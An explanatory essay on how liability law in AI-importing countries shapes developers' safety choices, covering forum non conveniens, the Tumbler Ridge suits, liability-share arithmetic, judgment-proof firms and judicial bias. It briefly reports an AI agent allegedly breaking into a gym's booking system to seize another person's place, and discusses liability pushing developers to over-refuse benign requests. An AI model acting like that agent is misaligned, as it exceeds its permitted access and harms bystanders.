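# How liability in countries that import AI affects what developers do about safety

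## Where AI is made, where it does harm, and what liability is

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It compensates the injured person, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. Both effects weaken when the company and the injured person are in different countries, under different courts. If a company in San Francisco trains an AI model and a product that runs on the model injures someone in Chile, Chilean courts have little power over the company because its offices and bank accounts are in California. Most countries are in Chile's position. Can they make foreign AI safer by making the foreign company pay?

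The *developer* is the company that trains a model and decides its safety features. A *deployer* is a company or public body that uses a developer's model in its own product or work. An *importing country* is one where an AI system developed elsewhere operates and may do harm. The *home country* is where the developer has its headquarters and most of its assets.

### Where the models come from and how they arrive

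Two countries produce most of the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The research group Epoch AI picks the models on this list by hand, so the count is not complete, but production is clearly concentrated. OpenAI released 19 of the year's 95 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

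A model can enter an importing country as a hosted service, like OpenAI's ChatGPT. People use it over the internet while the model stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can monitor use, close accounts, or change the model for everyone at once. There may be no local company between the developer and its users, or between the developer and bystanders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it would have raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which country's law should apply.

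A foreign model can also reach users through a local product. A bank, or a company that supplies software to clinics, sends its customers' questions to the model through an API (an interface that lets one program call on another) and presents the answers under its own name. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 models that Stanford HAI counted. Having a local company to sue makes things easier for the victim, but it may be bad for safety because that company cannot retrain the model.

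The third route is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The developer cannot monitor, correct or switch off a copy on a machine in the importing country, and may not know it is there. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release in 2025.

The routes can combine. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on one of Meta's open Llama models. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds that the cloud provider that hosts the model and the user who gave it the task could also be liable. In one of its examples, an Australian wanted to join a fitness class that was already full and asked an AI agent (software that carries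 out tasks by itself) to get a place. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservations and gave the Australian somebody else's spot.

### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Suppose Tran's medical chatbot tells a patient to double a dose, and the patient ends up in hospital. The kind of liability determines what the patient has to prove.

Under *negligence*, a defendant pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The patient must show that somebody failed to take such care, for instance in testing the model or building safeguards around it. If everyone was reasonably careful, the patient bears the loss. Negligence is hard to prove while nobody has settled what reasonable care in AI development looks like, though courts can sometimes infer it from what happened. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer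 fault from that alone, without examining the software.

Under *strict liability*, people are liable for harm they cause even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger biting off a hand and somebody's dynamite sending rubble flying. American courts reserve strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks for others even when done carefully. Weil wants it to apply to the most advanced AI. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to apply it that way under current American law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

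Product law falls between the two. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for its product, but the victim must still show a *defect*, a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the three kinds that American courts recognise. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode. A design defect is in the blueprint itself. A failure to warn leaves users ignorant of a risk that is not obvious. Most complaints about a model will presumably concern its design or its warnings, because every copy is the same. For design defects, most American courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, and for warnings they ask what was reasonable, so both tests are much like negligence even though the liability is called strict. Product law also applies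 only if courts accept that software is a product. Sharkey argues that they should, and the European Union has legislated that it is, in a Product Liability Directive that applies from December 2026.

A court that finds for the victim usually awards *compensatory damages*, which cover losses such as hospital bills, missed wages and pain. It may also award *punitive damages* to punish the defendant and deter others. These matter especially in arguments about AI because no company could fully compensate the victims of a true catastrophe, so the threat of having to do so adds little to its caution. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to causing an uninsurable disaster, so that the developer pays for the large risk while it still can. The scheme depends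 on near misses, and Weil concedes that it would not address a danger that gives no warning.

### How liability differs from regulation

A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, by writing rules, inspecting, refusing permission and imposing fines, which normally go to the state. Under liability, someone who has been harmed has to find a lawyer, sue and prove a case, and the money goes to that person. The EU's AI Act is a form of regulation. Axios notes that authorities can use it to fine a company that fails to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content, even if no one has been harmed.

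Sharkey would use both regulatory review and liability for AI, as the United States does for medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a drug before sale, and lawsuits later reveal dangers that the review missed. The agency has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers know far more about their own. The fear of being sued gives manufacturers a reason to keep testing and to report what they find.

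Liability appeals to importing countries because few governments have the staff to examine a frontier model, and liability leaves the search for safety measures to the company that understands the model best. But it covers only harms that a victim can trace to a defendant. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) doubts that misinformation during an election would give anyone a legal claim. He also expects liability to have little influence on governments that use AI, since many are immune from lawsuits and officials respond more to politics than to costs.

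### Why the home country's courts do not settle the matter

An injured person abroad could sue in the developer's home country, where the developer has its assets and a judgment can be enforced without a foreign court's cooperation. Foreigners who try this in the United States run into *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case it has the power to hear because a court elsewhere is better placed to hear it.

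The leading case arose from the crash of a small Piper Aztec in the Scottish Highlands in July 1976. The plane was on a charter flight, and the crash killed the pilot and five passengers, all of them Scottish. Piper had built the aircraft in Pennsylvania, and another company had made its propellers in Ohio. A first British report suggested mechanical failure, but a review board later found no evidence of defective equipment and thought that pilot error may have contributed. Gaynell Reyno, a legal secretary who had never met the victims, sued both manufacturers in California on behalf of the passengers' estates. She openly admitted that she chose an American court because American law was more generous. Scottish law had no strict liability in tort and let relatives claim only for "loss of support and society".

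The case moved to a federal court in Pennsylvania, which dismissed it. An appeals court revived it. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) the U.S. Supreme Court restored the dismissal, for reasons that reach well beyond aircraft:

- Less favourable law in the other country should ordinarily carry little weight. Otherwise foreign victims of American manufacturers could hardly ever be turned away, and more of them would come. The exception is a remedy so inadequate "that it is no remedy at all".
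- Judges can assume that people who sue at home have picked a convenient court. They cannot assume it of foreigners, whose choice deserves less deference.
- Much of the evidence was in Britain, and so were the charter company, the plane's owner and the pilot's estate, whom the manufacturers wanted to blame and could not bring into an American trial.

Reyno also argued that a trial in the United States would deter American companies from making defective products. The court replied that the extra deterrence was "likely to be insignificant" and did not justify the time and expense. It cited no evidence. The claim is plausible for one crash of an aircraft type that Americans also fly, because their own lawsuits already give the manufacturer a reason to avoid defects. It is weaker for a whole class of cases, because if American courts send away most people who suffer harm abroad, any deterrence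 from liability for that harm has to come from foreign courts.

The manufacturers could still be sued after the dismissal, because both had agreed to answer in the Scottish courts and to waive any defence that the claims were too late. So the doctrine moves a dispute to the importing country, whose own liability rules may well decide it. Courts can also treat victims of the same accident differently depending on their nationality. Kotuby (2009) describes a crash in Italy after which an American trial court dismissed the European families' claims against the manufacturer Cessna but only paused the American family's.

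AI developers now make the same argument. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. Survivors, families, the school district and the provincial government brought 41 lawsuits in California. In September, OpenAI asked the federal court there to dismiss them in favour of British Columbia's courts (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It pointed to the witnesses and records in the province and to the local police, mental-health services, schools and gun rules that the case would involve. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death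 could leave some families with little beyond funeral costs (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). After *Piper*, the point about the reviewers is probably the stronger one, unless a judge thinks that recovering little beyond funeral costs amounts to no remedy. The suits were still before the California court on December 5 (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

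OpenAI has argued the reverse in Ontario, where Canadian news publishers sued it for copyright infringement and it said the case belonged in an American court. The Ontario Court of Appeal rejected that argument in November 2026, according to *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026), published by The Canadian Press, which is one of the plaintiffs. The case concerns copyright rather than personal injury, and OpenAI was contesting whether the court had jurisdiction at all. Still, a Canadian claimant can expect a dispute over where the case should be heard, whether they sue in Canada or the United States.

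Even a foreigner whose case stays in the American courts depends on American law, which American legislators can narrow. They could cap damages or shield developers who follow certain procedures, and voters in other countries would have no say. Stanford HAI finds that federal policy has shifted towards deregulation while the states have passed a record number of AI bills, though this deregulation need not affect liability. Constitutional law can also narrow claims. In November OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss all the Tumbler Ridge suits, partly on the ground that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

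### Weil's objection, and what has to go right

That leaves the importing country's own courts. The best-known doubt about them comes from Weil, who nevertheless thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance. In *The limits of liability*, he warns that a country that imposes strong liability when others don't gives developers a reason to move to more lenient countries. They would still owe damages for injuries in the strict country, but a judgment may be hard to enforce against a developer without substantial assets there.

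Of the two problems this objection raises, relocation should worry a home country, which has developers to lose, while enforcement is the real difficulty for an importing country. An importing country has few or no developers to lose, and a developer that moves from California to somewhere more lenient was already out of its reach.

As a remedy, Weil suggests a treaty under which each country enforces the other's liability judgments. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is an attempt at a general agreement of this sort. For AI, the bargain looks lopsided because the home country would help foreign courts take money from its own companies but get few such judgments enforced in return, since it imports little AI from the other side.

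Collecting the money is also only one link in the chain. For liability in an importing country to change what a developer does about safety, all of the following have to hold:

1. The importing country's law gives victims a claim for the kind of harm that AI does there, at a level that reflects the harm.
2. That claim reaches the developer, and does not stop at the local deployer.
3. Victims discover that an AI system hurt them, sue, and win in a court that has power over the developer.
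4. The developer pays, because it has assets within reach or because another country's courts enforce the judgment.
5. The cost stays with the developer. A contract can push it onto the deployer, and a higher price can push it onto customers.
6. Making the model safer costs the developer less than paying the claims, leaving the country, or switching off a feature there.

Even if the sixth condition holds, the developer still has to choose whether to make the safer version for that country alone or for everyone.

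## How liability in several countries enters one developer's safety decision

A developer usually trains one model and offers it in many countries, each with its own courts. In deciding how safe to make the model, the developer weighs the cost of safety against the liability it expects to pay across all those countries. So whether one country's liability law changes the model depends partly on the law in the others.

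### The developer's choice

Economists usually start with one injurer and one court. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) presents a standard version of this model. The injurer spends x on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the efficient level of care minimizes this sum. Beyond that level, extra care costs more than the harm it prevents.

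For a developer active in several countries, let s be the safety level of its model, c(s) the yearly cost of reaching that level, and H_j(s) the expected yearly harm in country j. The *liability share* L_j is the fraction of that harm that the developer expects to pay for. The developer then chooses s to minimise

c(s) + Σ_j L_j × H_j(s)

where the sum runs over every country. In other words, it keeps making the model safer as long as an extra dollar of safety saves it more than a dollar in expected payments. If every L_j is 1, the developer pays for all the harm, so its sum is the same as society's and its choice is efficient. If the shares are lower, it ignores part of the harm and stops too early.

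This result holds only if c(s) includes everything that people lose when a model becomes safer, and a developer's own accounts will leave some of those losses out. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks a model for code that somebody could also use to injure a third party. A developer that is strictly liable for the misuse has a strong reason to refuse, even if the user probably means no harm, because it would pay for the rare injury but capture only part of the benefit. Weil proposes that governments subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not remove the developer's reason to refuse this request, and that a subsidy precise enough to do so would take great expertise to run. So where a capability has both good and bad uses, a share of 1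 can make a developer too cautious.

### What goes into the liability share

The share of the harm that the developer pays for is the product of four fractions: the fraction of the harm for which victims bring a claim, the fraction of those claims they win, the fraction of the judgments they collect, and the fraction of the loss that the law compensates. If half of the victims claim, half of the claimants win, half of the winners collect, and the law covers 80% of the loss, the developer pays for 10% of the harm (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8).

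Because the fractions multiply, if any one of them is zero, the others don't matter. A legislature that doubles the chance of winning achieves nothing if nobody can collect. If all four are above zero, making every judgment collectable would double the share to 20%, and so would getting every victim to claim. The easiest reform may therefore leave the standard of liability unchanged.

Under wrongful-death rules as narrow as Scotland's in the *Piper* case, the last fraction keeps the share small even if every family sues, wins and collects.

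The developer's safety decision depends on the share of the harm it expects to pay for, and it has little evidence for estimating that share in a country whose courts have never decided an AI case. It will also have to pay its own lawyers in many cases that it wins, so even a weak claim can raise its costs.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety measure costs $60 million a year and covers every user in the world. Each year it prevents harm worth $20 million in the home country, $50 million in country A and $30 million in country B. The measure is worth having because it prevents $100 million of harm for $60 million. But the developer compares the $60 million with the liability payments it avoids, which depend on its liability share in each of the three countries.

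| Share at home, in A, in B | Payments avoided | Does the developer adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60%, 10% | 4 + 30 + 3 = 37 | No |
| 20%, 90%, 10% | 4 + 45 + 3 = 52 | No |
| 20%, 90%, 50% | 4 + 45 + 15 = 64 | Yes, everywhere |

Country A's large reform in the second row does not change the developer's decision. To change it alone, A would need a share of 106%, which means charging the developer more than the harm it does there. When B then raises its share from 10% to 50%, the developer adopts the measure for people in all three countries.

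If A had stayed at 60%, B's reform would have brought the total to only 49. Somebody who studied only B would therefore be wrong to give it all the credit, and somebody who studied only A would be wrong to conclude that liability had failed. The home country gets 20 of protection without changing its law, which gives every government a reason to leave reform to others.

### Fitting the measure in one country, or leaving it

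Suppose the developer can also fit the measure in A alone, at a cost of 40. With the shares in the last row, the worldwide version leaves it 4 better off (64 − 60) and the version for A leaves it 5 better off (45 − 40), so it fits the measure only in A. Covering the home country and B as well would cost another 20 and prevent harm of 50, but it would save the developer only 19 in payments.

A's position is stronger than before, because at a 90% share it gets the measure whatever B does. The countries that were relying on A lose out. B can still bring back the worldwide version by raising its share to a little over 53%, because covering everyone then pays better than covering only A. So the cost of making a regional version matters as much as the level of liability.

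The developer can also leave A. Suppose yearly harm in A is 70 without the measure and 20 with it. At a 90% share, serving A without the measure costs the developer 63 in liability. Serving it with the measure costs 40 for the measure and 18 for the remaining harm, or 58 in total. If the developer earns less than 58 a year in A, before safety and liability costs, it is better off withdrawing. At A's old share of 60%, the cheaper way to serve A was to skip the measure and pay 42. A developer that earns 50 in A would therefore sell the less safe product there at a 60% share but withdraw at 90%.

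A developer leaves a country when its profit there, before safety and liability costs, is less than the minimum it could spend on the two combined. Users there avoid the harm but lose the product, and the developer does not count their loss. It can also withdraw partially by switching off one risky feature. Leaving is much less effective at limiting liability for an open-weight model, because copies already in the country keep running and may lead to more claims.

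### When the harm is larger than the developer can pay

So far the shares have been the same for small and large harms, but they can differ because a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the damages it owes. In Shavell's example, an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that would create a $100,000 liability exactly like one that would create a $30,000 liability, since it would lose everything either way.

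Shavell concludes that such injurers take up dangerous activities too readily and take too little care once they have started. For example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. Under strict liability, an injurer whose assets are below a certain level takes no care, and above that level its care rises with its assets.

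The gap between the harm an AI developer causes and the damages it can pay can be very large. Suppose a developer with $5 billion faces a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a precaution costing $50 million would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $500 million in expected harm but save the developer only $25 million in expected payments, so the developer rejects it. A precaution that reduced the harm from $100 billion to $20 billion would save the developer nothing, because either judgment would bankrupt it.

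Borders make this worse because courts in an importing country can collect only from the wealth they can reach, directly or with another country's help. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is judgment-proof in a country where it has only a small sales office if courts elsewhere refuse to enforce the judgment. If a catastrophe struck many countries at once, all their victims would also be claiming against the same assets, and those whose courts could reach the assets most easily would have a clear advantage.

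Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object that earlier writers failed to distinguish defendants who cannot pay from defendants whom nobody manages to hold liable. If only one victim in ten sues, the developer underpays for small and large harms alike, and a court could in principle correct this by multiplying the award by ten. But increasing an award has no effect once the award exceeds the assets the court can reach.

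Shavell finds the problem milder under negligence, because a careful injurer isn't liable. Country A, for example, has a 60% share. Under strict liability, fitting the measure in A alone saves the developer 30 and costs 40, so it doesn't fit the measure. Under negligence, if A's courts regard the measure as reasonable care, a developer that fits it spends 40 and owes nothing. Without the measure, the developer would owe 60% of 70, or 42, so it fits the measure.

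I would not rely too heavily on this advantage. Victims have to prove carelessness, which lowers the share, and if the share falls below about 57%, the developer skips the measure. The advantage also disappears if courts charge a careless developer only for the harm the measure would have prevented, because skipping it then costs the developer 30.

The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, which makes the insurer's money available to pay a court judgment. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that this tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens it if they cannot. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, the company has less reason to train them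 than when its own $200 million was at stake. An insurer of AI would need to judge a developer's testing and safeguards, which is hard even for specialists.

A government could instead admit only companies with enough assets, though this would exclude some that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell describes a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million. He also considers direct regulation of safety, which depends on the regulator's knowledge rather than the injurer's wealth.

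### Charging for near misses

Weil's punitive damages for near misses are meant to cover harm so large that the damages for it couldn't be collected. He explained the arithmetic to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Suppose a system does some ordinary harm, and its release also carried two much larger risks: a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The first risk comes to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000, counting only people now alive. Filan said American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, which puts the two risks at about $81 billion.

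Weil would spread that sum over all the cases where compensation is practical, with more going to those where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. If courts expected a hundred equally relevant cases, each would add about $810 million to ordinary damages. The developer would then have a reason to guard against the catastrophe itself, even though nobody could ever collect damages for it.

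The threshold between ordinary and punitive damages depends on how much a company can insure. Weil told Filan that current policies cover at most around $10 billion, although his own paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would set the threshold low at first and let a developer raise it by showing that it had bought more insurance.

There are several difficulties with this beyond the need for near misses:

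- The award can itself be too large to collect. If only one near miss occurs and it carries the whole $81 billion, the developer is judgment-proof again. The scheme needs many small warnings, or a very rich defendant.
- American courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far these can exceed the compensation. Weil wants to change the first rule, but a legislature can't change the second.
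- Experts disagree about the risk by orders of magnitude. If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the $80 billion for extinction would become $800 billion. Weil answers that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased, because developers respond to the average award. That is true of random errors, but a jury that has just heard about an injury may well lean one way.
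- If ten countries each charge for the whole world's risk, the developer pays for it ten times. If each charges only for its own residents, the total is right, but a small country's award is small. Courts abroad are also often unwilling to enforce punitive damages.

Because of the last point, the scheme suits the home country better than an importing one. California could apply it to companies whose assets are there.

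### Whether customers and regulators already do the job

All of this assumes that a developer would neglect safety without liability. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that this is often false for widely sold products, because dangerous products lose customers. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules, and Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration, even though the cars may have had no mechanical fault. Regulators also push companies to make products safer. The benefit of product liability is only the safety it adds beyond these two pressures, which Polinsky and Shavell think is usually small. Product liability is also expensive, since legal costs exceed a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

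In the worked example, suppose the measure would also save the developer 25 a year in lost sales. At the original shares, it would then save 62 (37 + 25), more than its cost of 60, so the developer would adopt it even without reforms in A or B. Those reforms would make the developer pay more for any remaining harm and would add lawyers' fees.

The evidence comes from three American industries in which lawsuits increased sharply:

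- **Small aircraft.** Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for years, and afterwards it fell more slowly.
- **Cars.** John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on deaths between 1950 and 1988. In five case studies of particular safety problems, he concluded that liability was never necessary for the improvement, though in some it was enough by itself or brought the change sooner.
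- **The vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.** Lawsuits rose from two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, and the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) argues that this evidence concerns the wrong change in the law. The studies measure what happened when American courts moved from negligence to the stricter product liability of the 1960s and 1970s. They don't show how safe products would be if victims could not sue at all, which is what Polinsky and Shavell need to know. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products. A plane that tends to crash is useless, so its maker has a strong reason to fix it, while biology and regulation leave a vaccine maker few alternative designs.

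They also doubt that the other two forces would work as well without lawsuits. Customers react late. For example, Firestone's defective tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Lawsuits can uncover the facts that journalists then report and regulators act on. If liability and regulation duplicate each other, that is as good an argument for abolishing the regulation as for abolishing liability. Polinsky and Shavell stood by their conclusion in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010).

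I think Goldberg and Zipursky have the stronger argument about the studies. This matters for importing countries because many of them would go from almost no claims against foreign developers to some, while the studies are about going from some to more. But the studies' failure to address the first change does not show that liability works, and the positive evidence Goldberg and Zipursky offer is also thin. It includes a 1983 interview study in which executives of large firms said product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, but often could not tell what it required of them.

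### Victims who are not customers

Even Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for harm to strangers. A pizzeria loses business if its pizza poisons customers, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. They also cite the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next. One quarter's revenue is weak evidence because it moves with the price of oil, but the reasoning is sound, since customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

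Many victims of AI are in the pedestrian's position. The people killed in Tumbler Ridge were not harmed as users of ChatGPT, and neither was the Australian mayor whom it linked to a bribery scandal. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, point out that such victims have no contract with anyone who makes or runs the system, so they cannot bargain for a safer one. When the victims are not users, the 25 in lost sales may be close to zero, and the developer's incentive to prevent the harm has to come from liability.

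Polinsky and Shavell's argument is stronger for harm to users. Leading chatbots are very widely used, and the press reports their failures eagerly. But Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers react weakly to harm that is hard to trace or appears years later, and much harm from AI is like that. A patient who gets bad advice from a clinic's chatbot may not know whose model produced it. The clinic's software supplier might know and could switch to another developer, so the developer can still face some pressure. That pressure would probably be weaker in a small importing country, whose customers bring in little revenue and whose news rarely reaches the developer's main market.

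AI is also less regulated than cars or medicines. Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) "anemic", though he is writing mainly about the United States, and the EU has its AI Act. But most importing countries have no AI regulator comparable to an aviation or medicines agency, so liability matters more there.

Goldberg and Zipursky's point about information also has some support. A judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation has ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, which outsiders could hardly have obtained otherwise. But Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because their findings can help plaintiffs. Sharkey instead expects fear of lawsuits to keep manufacturers testing.

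Liability could encourage developers to test for dangers or discourage them from looking for and recording them, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the rule. If courts hold a developer liable for dangers that it should have discovered, it has a reason to test, because ignorance is a poor defence. If the largest awards require proof of recklessness, it has a reason to avoid creating records, because an internal memo about a danger could be used as that proof. Weil's punitive damages would have this problem under the current American threshold. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or neutral experts need the power to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

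## Why an importing country may set liability too high or too low

The worked example treated each country's liability share as fixed. In practice, legislators, judges and juries set it, and they answer to people in their own country. They may make foreign developers pay for more than the harm those developers cause, because residents receive the awards and the money comes from abroad. They may also set liability too low, because a developer can leave the market, its government can retaliate, and other countries' laws may already be making the product safer.

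### Awards at home, costs elsewhere

The American states are a useful test because each has its own product liability law and buys most of its goods from other states. Krauss (2002), in *Product Liability and Game Theory*, argues that this traps them in a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off. A state can keep a neutral rule or adopt one that exploits out-of-state manufacturers. In each cell below, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

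| | B keeps a neutral rule | B exploits outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps a neutral rule | 40, 40 | −10, 55 |
| A exploits outsiders | 55, −10 | 5, 5 |

If B is neutral, A gets 55 by exploiting outsiders and 40 by staying neutral. If B exploits outsiders, A gets 5 by doing the same and loses 10 by staying neutral. A therefore does better by exploiting outsiders, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so each gets 5, when each could have had 40 if both had stayed neutral. Krauss picked the numbers arbitrarily, and only their order matters.

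At least one judge reasoned like this openly. Richard Neely of West Virginia's highest court wrote in a 1988 book that he would keep redistributing wealth from out-of-state companies to injured residents as long as he was allowed to. "Not only is my sleep enhanced when I give someone else's money away", he explained, but the plaintiffs and their friends would re-elect him. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok quote the book in *Exporting Tort Awards*, an article in Regulation that summarizes their research on whether other judges behave the same way.

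Neely's court acted on the idea in 1991, in *Blankenship v. General Motors*. A driver who had carelessly crashed his car claimed that its poor design made his injuries worse. Some courts required such a plaintiff to prove that a safer design was practicable and which injuries it would have prevented. Others put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. By Krauss's account, the West Virginia court thought the first approach more sensible but adopted the second, because car prices already included the cost of generous awards in other states and West Virginians were paying for a benefit they did not get. The court announced that whenever states disagreed about a rule in such cases, it would adopt the one most favourable to the plaintiff.

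The strategy depends on manufacturers charging one price everywhere. Suppose 3 million of an AI developer's 60 million subscribers live in one country, and its courts start awarding residents an extra $18 million a year. If the developer recovers the money by raising its price worldwide, each subscriber pays 30 cents more a year. The country's subscribers then pay $900,000 of the $18 million its victims receive.

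Krauss assumes that the neutral rule is already the best one, so anything harsher is wasteful. That may not be true in a country where victims rarely sue or collect. If a developer pays for only 10% of the harm it does there, courts that double every award bring the developer closer to paying for all of the harm, whatever the courts' motives.

A country also has less power over a foreign company than West Virginia has over General Motors. The US Constitution obliges American states to honour each other's judgments but not those of foreign courts, and some American laws block certain foreign judgments. A country can therefore allow very large awards and still collect little of the money.

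### What elected judges did

In *Court Politics*, Tabarrok and Helland (1999) looked for evidence of Neely's motive in more than 7,000 personal injury cases across 48 states. Ten states chose their judges in partisan elections, where candidates run under a party label. The rest appointed judges or elected them without party labels. If judges favour voters over outsiders, awards against out-of-state companies should be especially high in the ten partisan states.

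| Average award against | Partisan elections | Other states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state companies | $652,720 | $384,540 | $268,180 |
| In-state defendants | $276,320 | $207,957 | $68,363 |

Out-of-state companies paid more everywhere, but that doesn't prove bias, since they also tend to be larger and juries may award more when the defendant is rich. Comparing electoral systems avoids this problem. Partisan elections were associated with awards that were $268,180 higher against out-of-state companies and $68,363 higher against in-state defendants, though the smaller difference was not statistically significant, according to a summary the two wrote for the Independent Institute. They estimate the additional bias against outsiders as the gap between these differences, about $200,000.

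The ten states might also have had laws that were more generous to plaintiffs. *The Effect of Electoral Institutions on Tort Awards* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2002) tests this by comparing state and federal courts. When the parties come from different states, a federal court can often hear the case, and it applies the same state law, but its judges are appointed for life. In state courts, moving an otherwise average case to a partisan state raised the expected award by about 23%, or $233,000. In federal courts, it made no systematic difference. This suggests that the higher awards were due to the judges' incentives rather than the law. However, the state and federal cases may differ in other ways, because a plaintiff can often keep a case out of federal court by also suing a local distributor.

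The working-paper version of *The Effect of Electoral Institutions on Tort Awards*, which drew on 75,000 awards, estimated a 42% gap in average awards between states that elect judges in partisan elections and other states when a resident sued an out-of-state defendant. It attributed about two thirds of the gap to bias against outsiders and the rest to higher awards against businesses generally. Most cases came out much the same under either system, but partisan states had more awards above $500,000, and a few very large awards pull up the averages.

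The effect may be weaker in other countries. Few elect their judges, and Helland and Tabarrok (2006) note in *Judge and Jury* that nearly all countries try civil cases without juries. A career judge in Chile or Denmark does not risk losing an election by ruling for OpenAI. In that respect, most foreign courts are more like the federal courts, where the effect vanished.

Judges without elections to win may still favour their compatriots, and the evidence from American federal courts is mixed:

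- Clermont and Eisenberg (2007), in *Xenophilia or Xenophobia in U.S. Courts?*, found that foreigners won more often than Americans did. They attribute this to which cases go to judgment: foreigners who are wary of American courts may fight only their stronger cases.
- Moore, in *Xenophobia in American Courts*, studied over 4,000 patent cases. When a domestic party faced a foreign one before a jury, the domestic party won 64% of the time. Before judges, the two sides won equally often.
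- Choudhury, Jandhyala and Nandkumar (2025), in *Economic nationalism and the home court advantage*, examined 58,754 patent disputes decided between 1983 and 2016 and found that domestic companies did better than foreign ones.

Patent disputes are weak evidence of how a Brazilian court would treat an American developer. They are usually between companies, so they don't show the effect of sympathy for an injured person, and these cases come from the country that exports the most AI. In importing countries, the pressure Neely described probably falls more on the legislature, which does face voters and can write a statute whose main targets are all foreign.

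### When local buyers pay for their own courts

Krauss points out that the dilemma disappears if manufacturers can set a different price in each state. A state then gets 5 from exploiting outsiders and 40 from neutrality, whatever the other state does, because it bears the cost of its own bad rule. Klerman (2012), in *Personal Jurisdiction and Product Liability*, bases a general defence of local lawsuits on this point. If victims sue in the state where they bought the product, manufacturers can charge more in states with harsh courts. Residents then pay for the protection they receive, which gives their legislators a reason to weigh its benefits against its cost.

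In the example above, the developer would add the whole $18 million to the bills of its 3 million local subscribers, or $6 each per year. The country would gain nothing overall from an excessive award, and it would lose the lawyers' fees.

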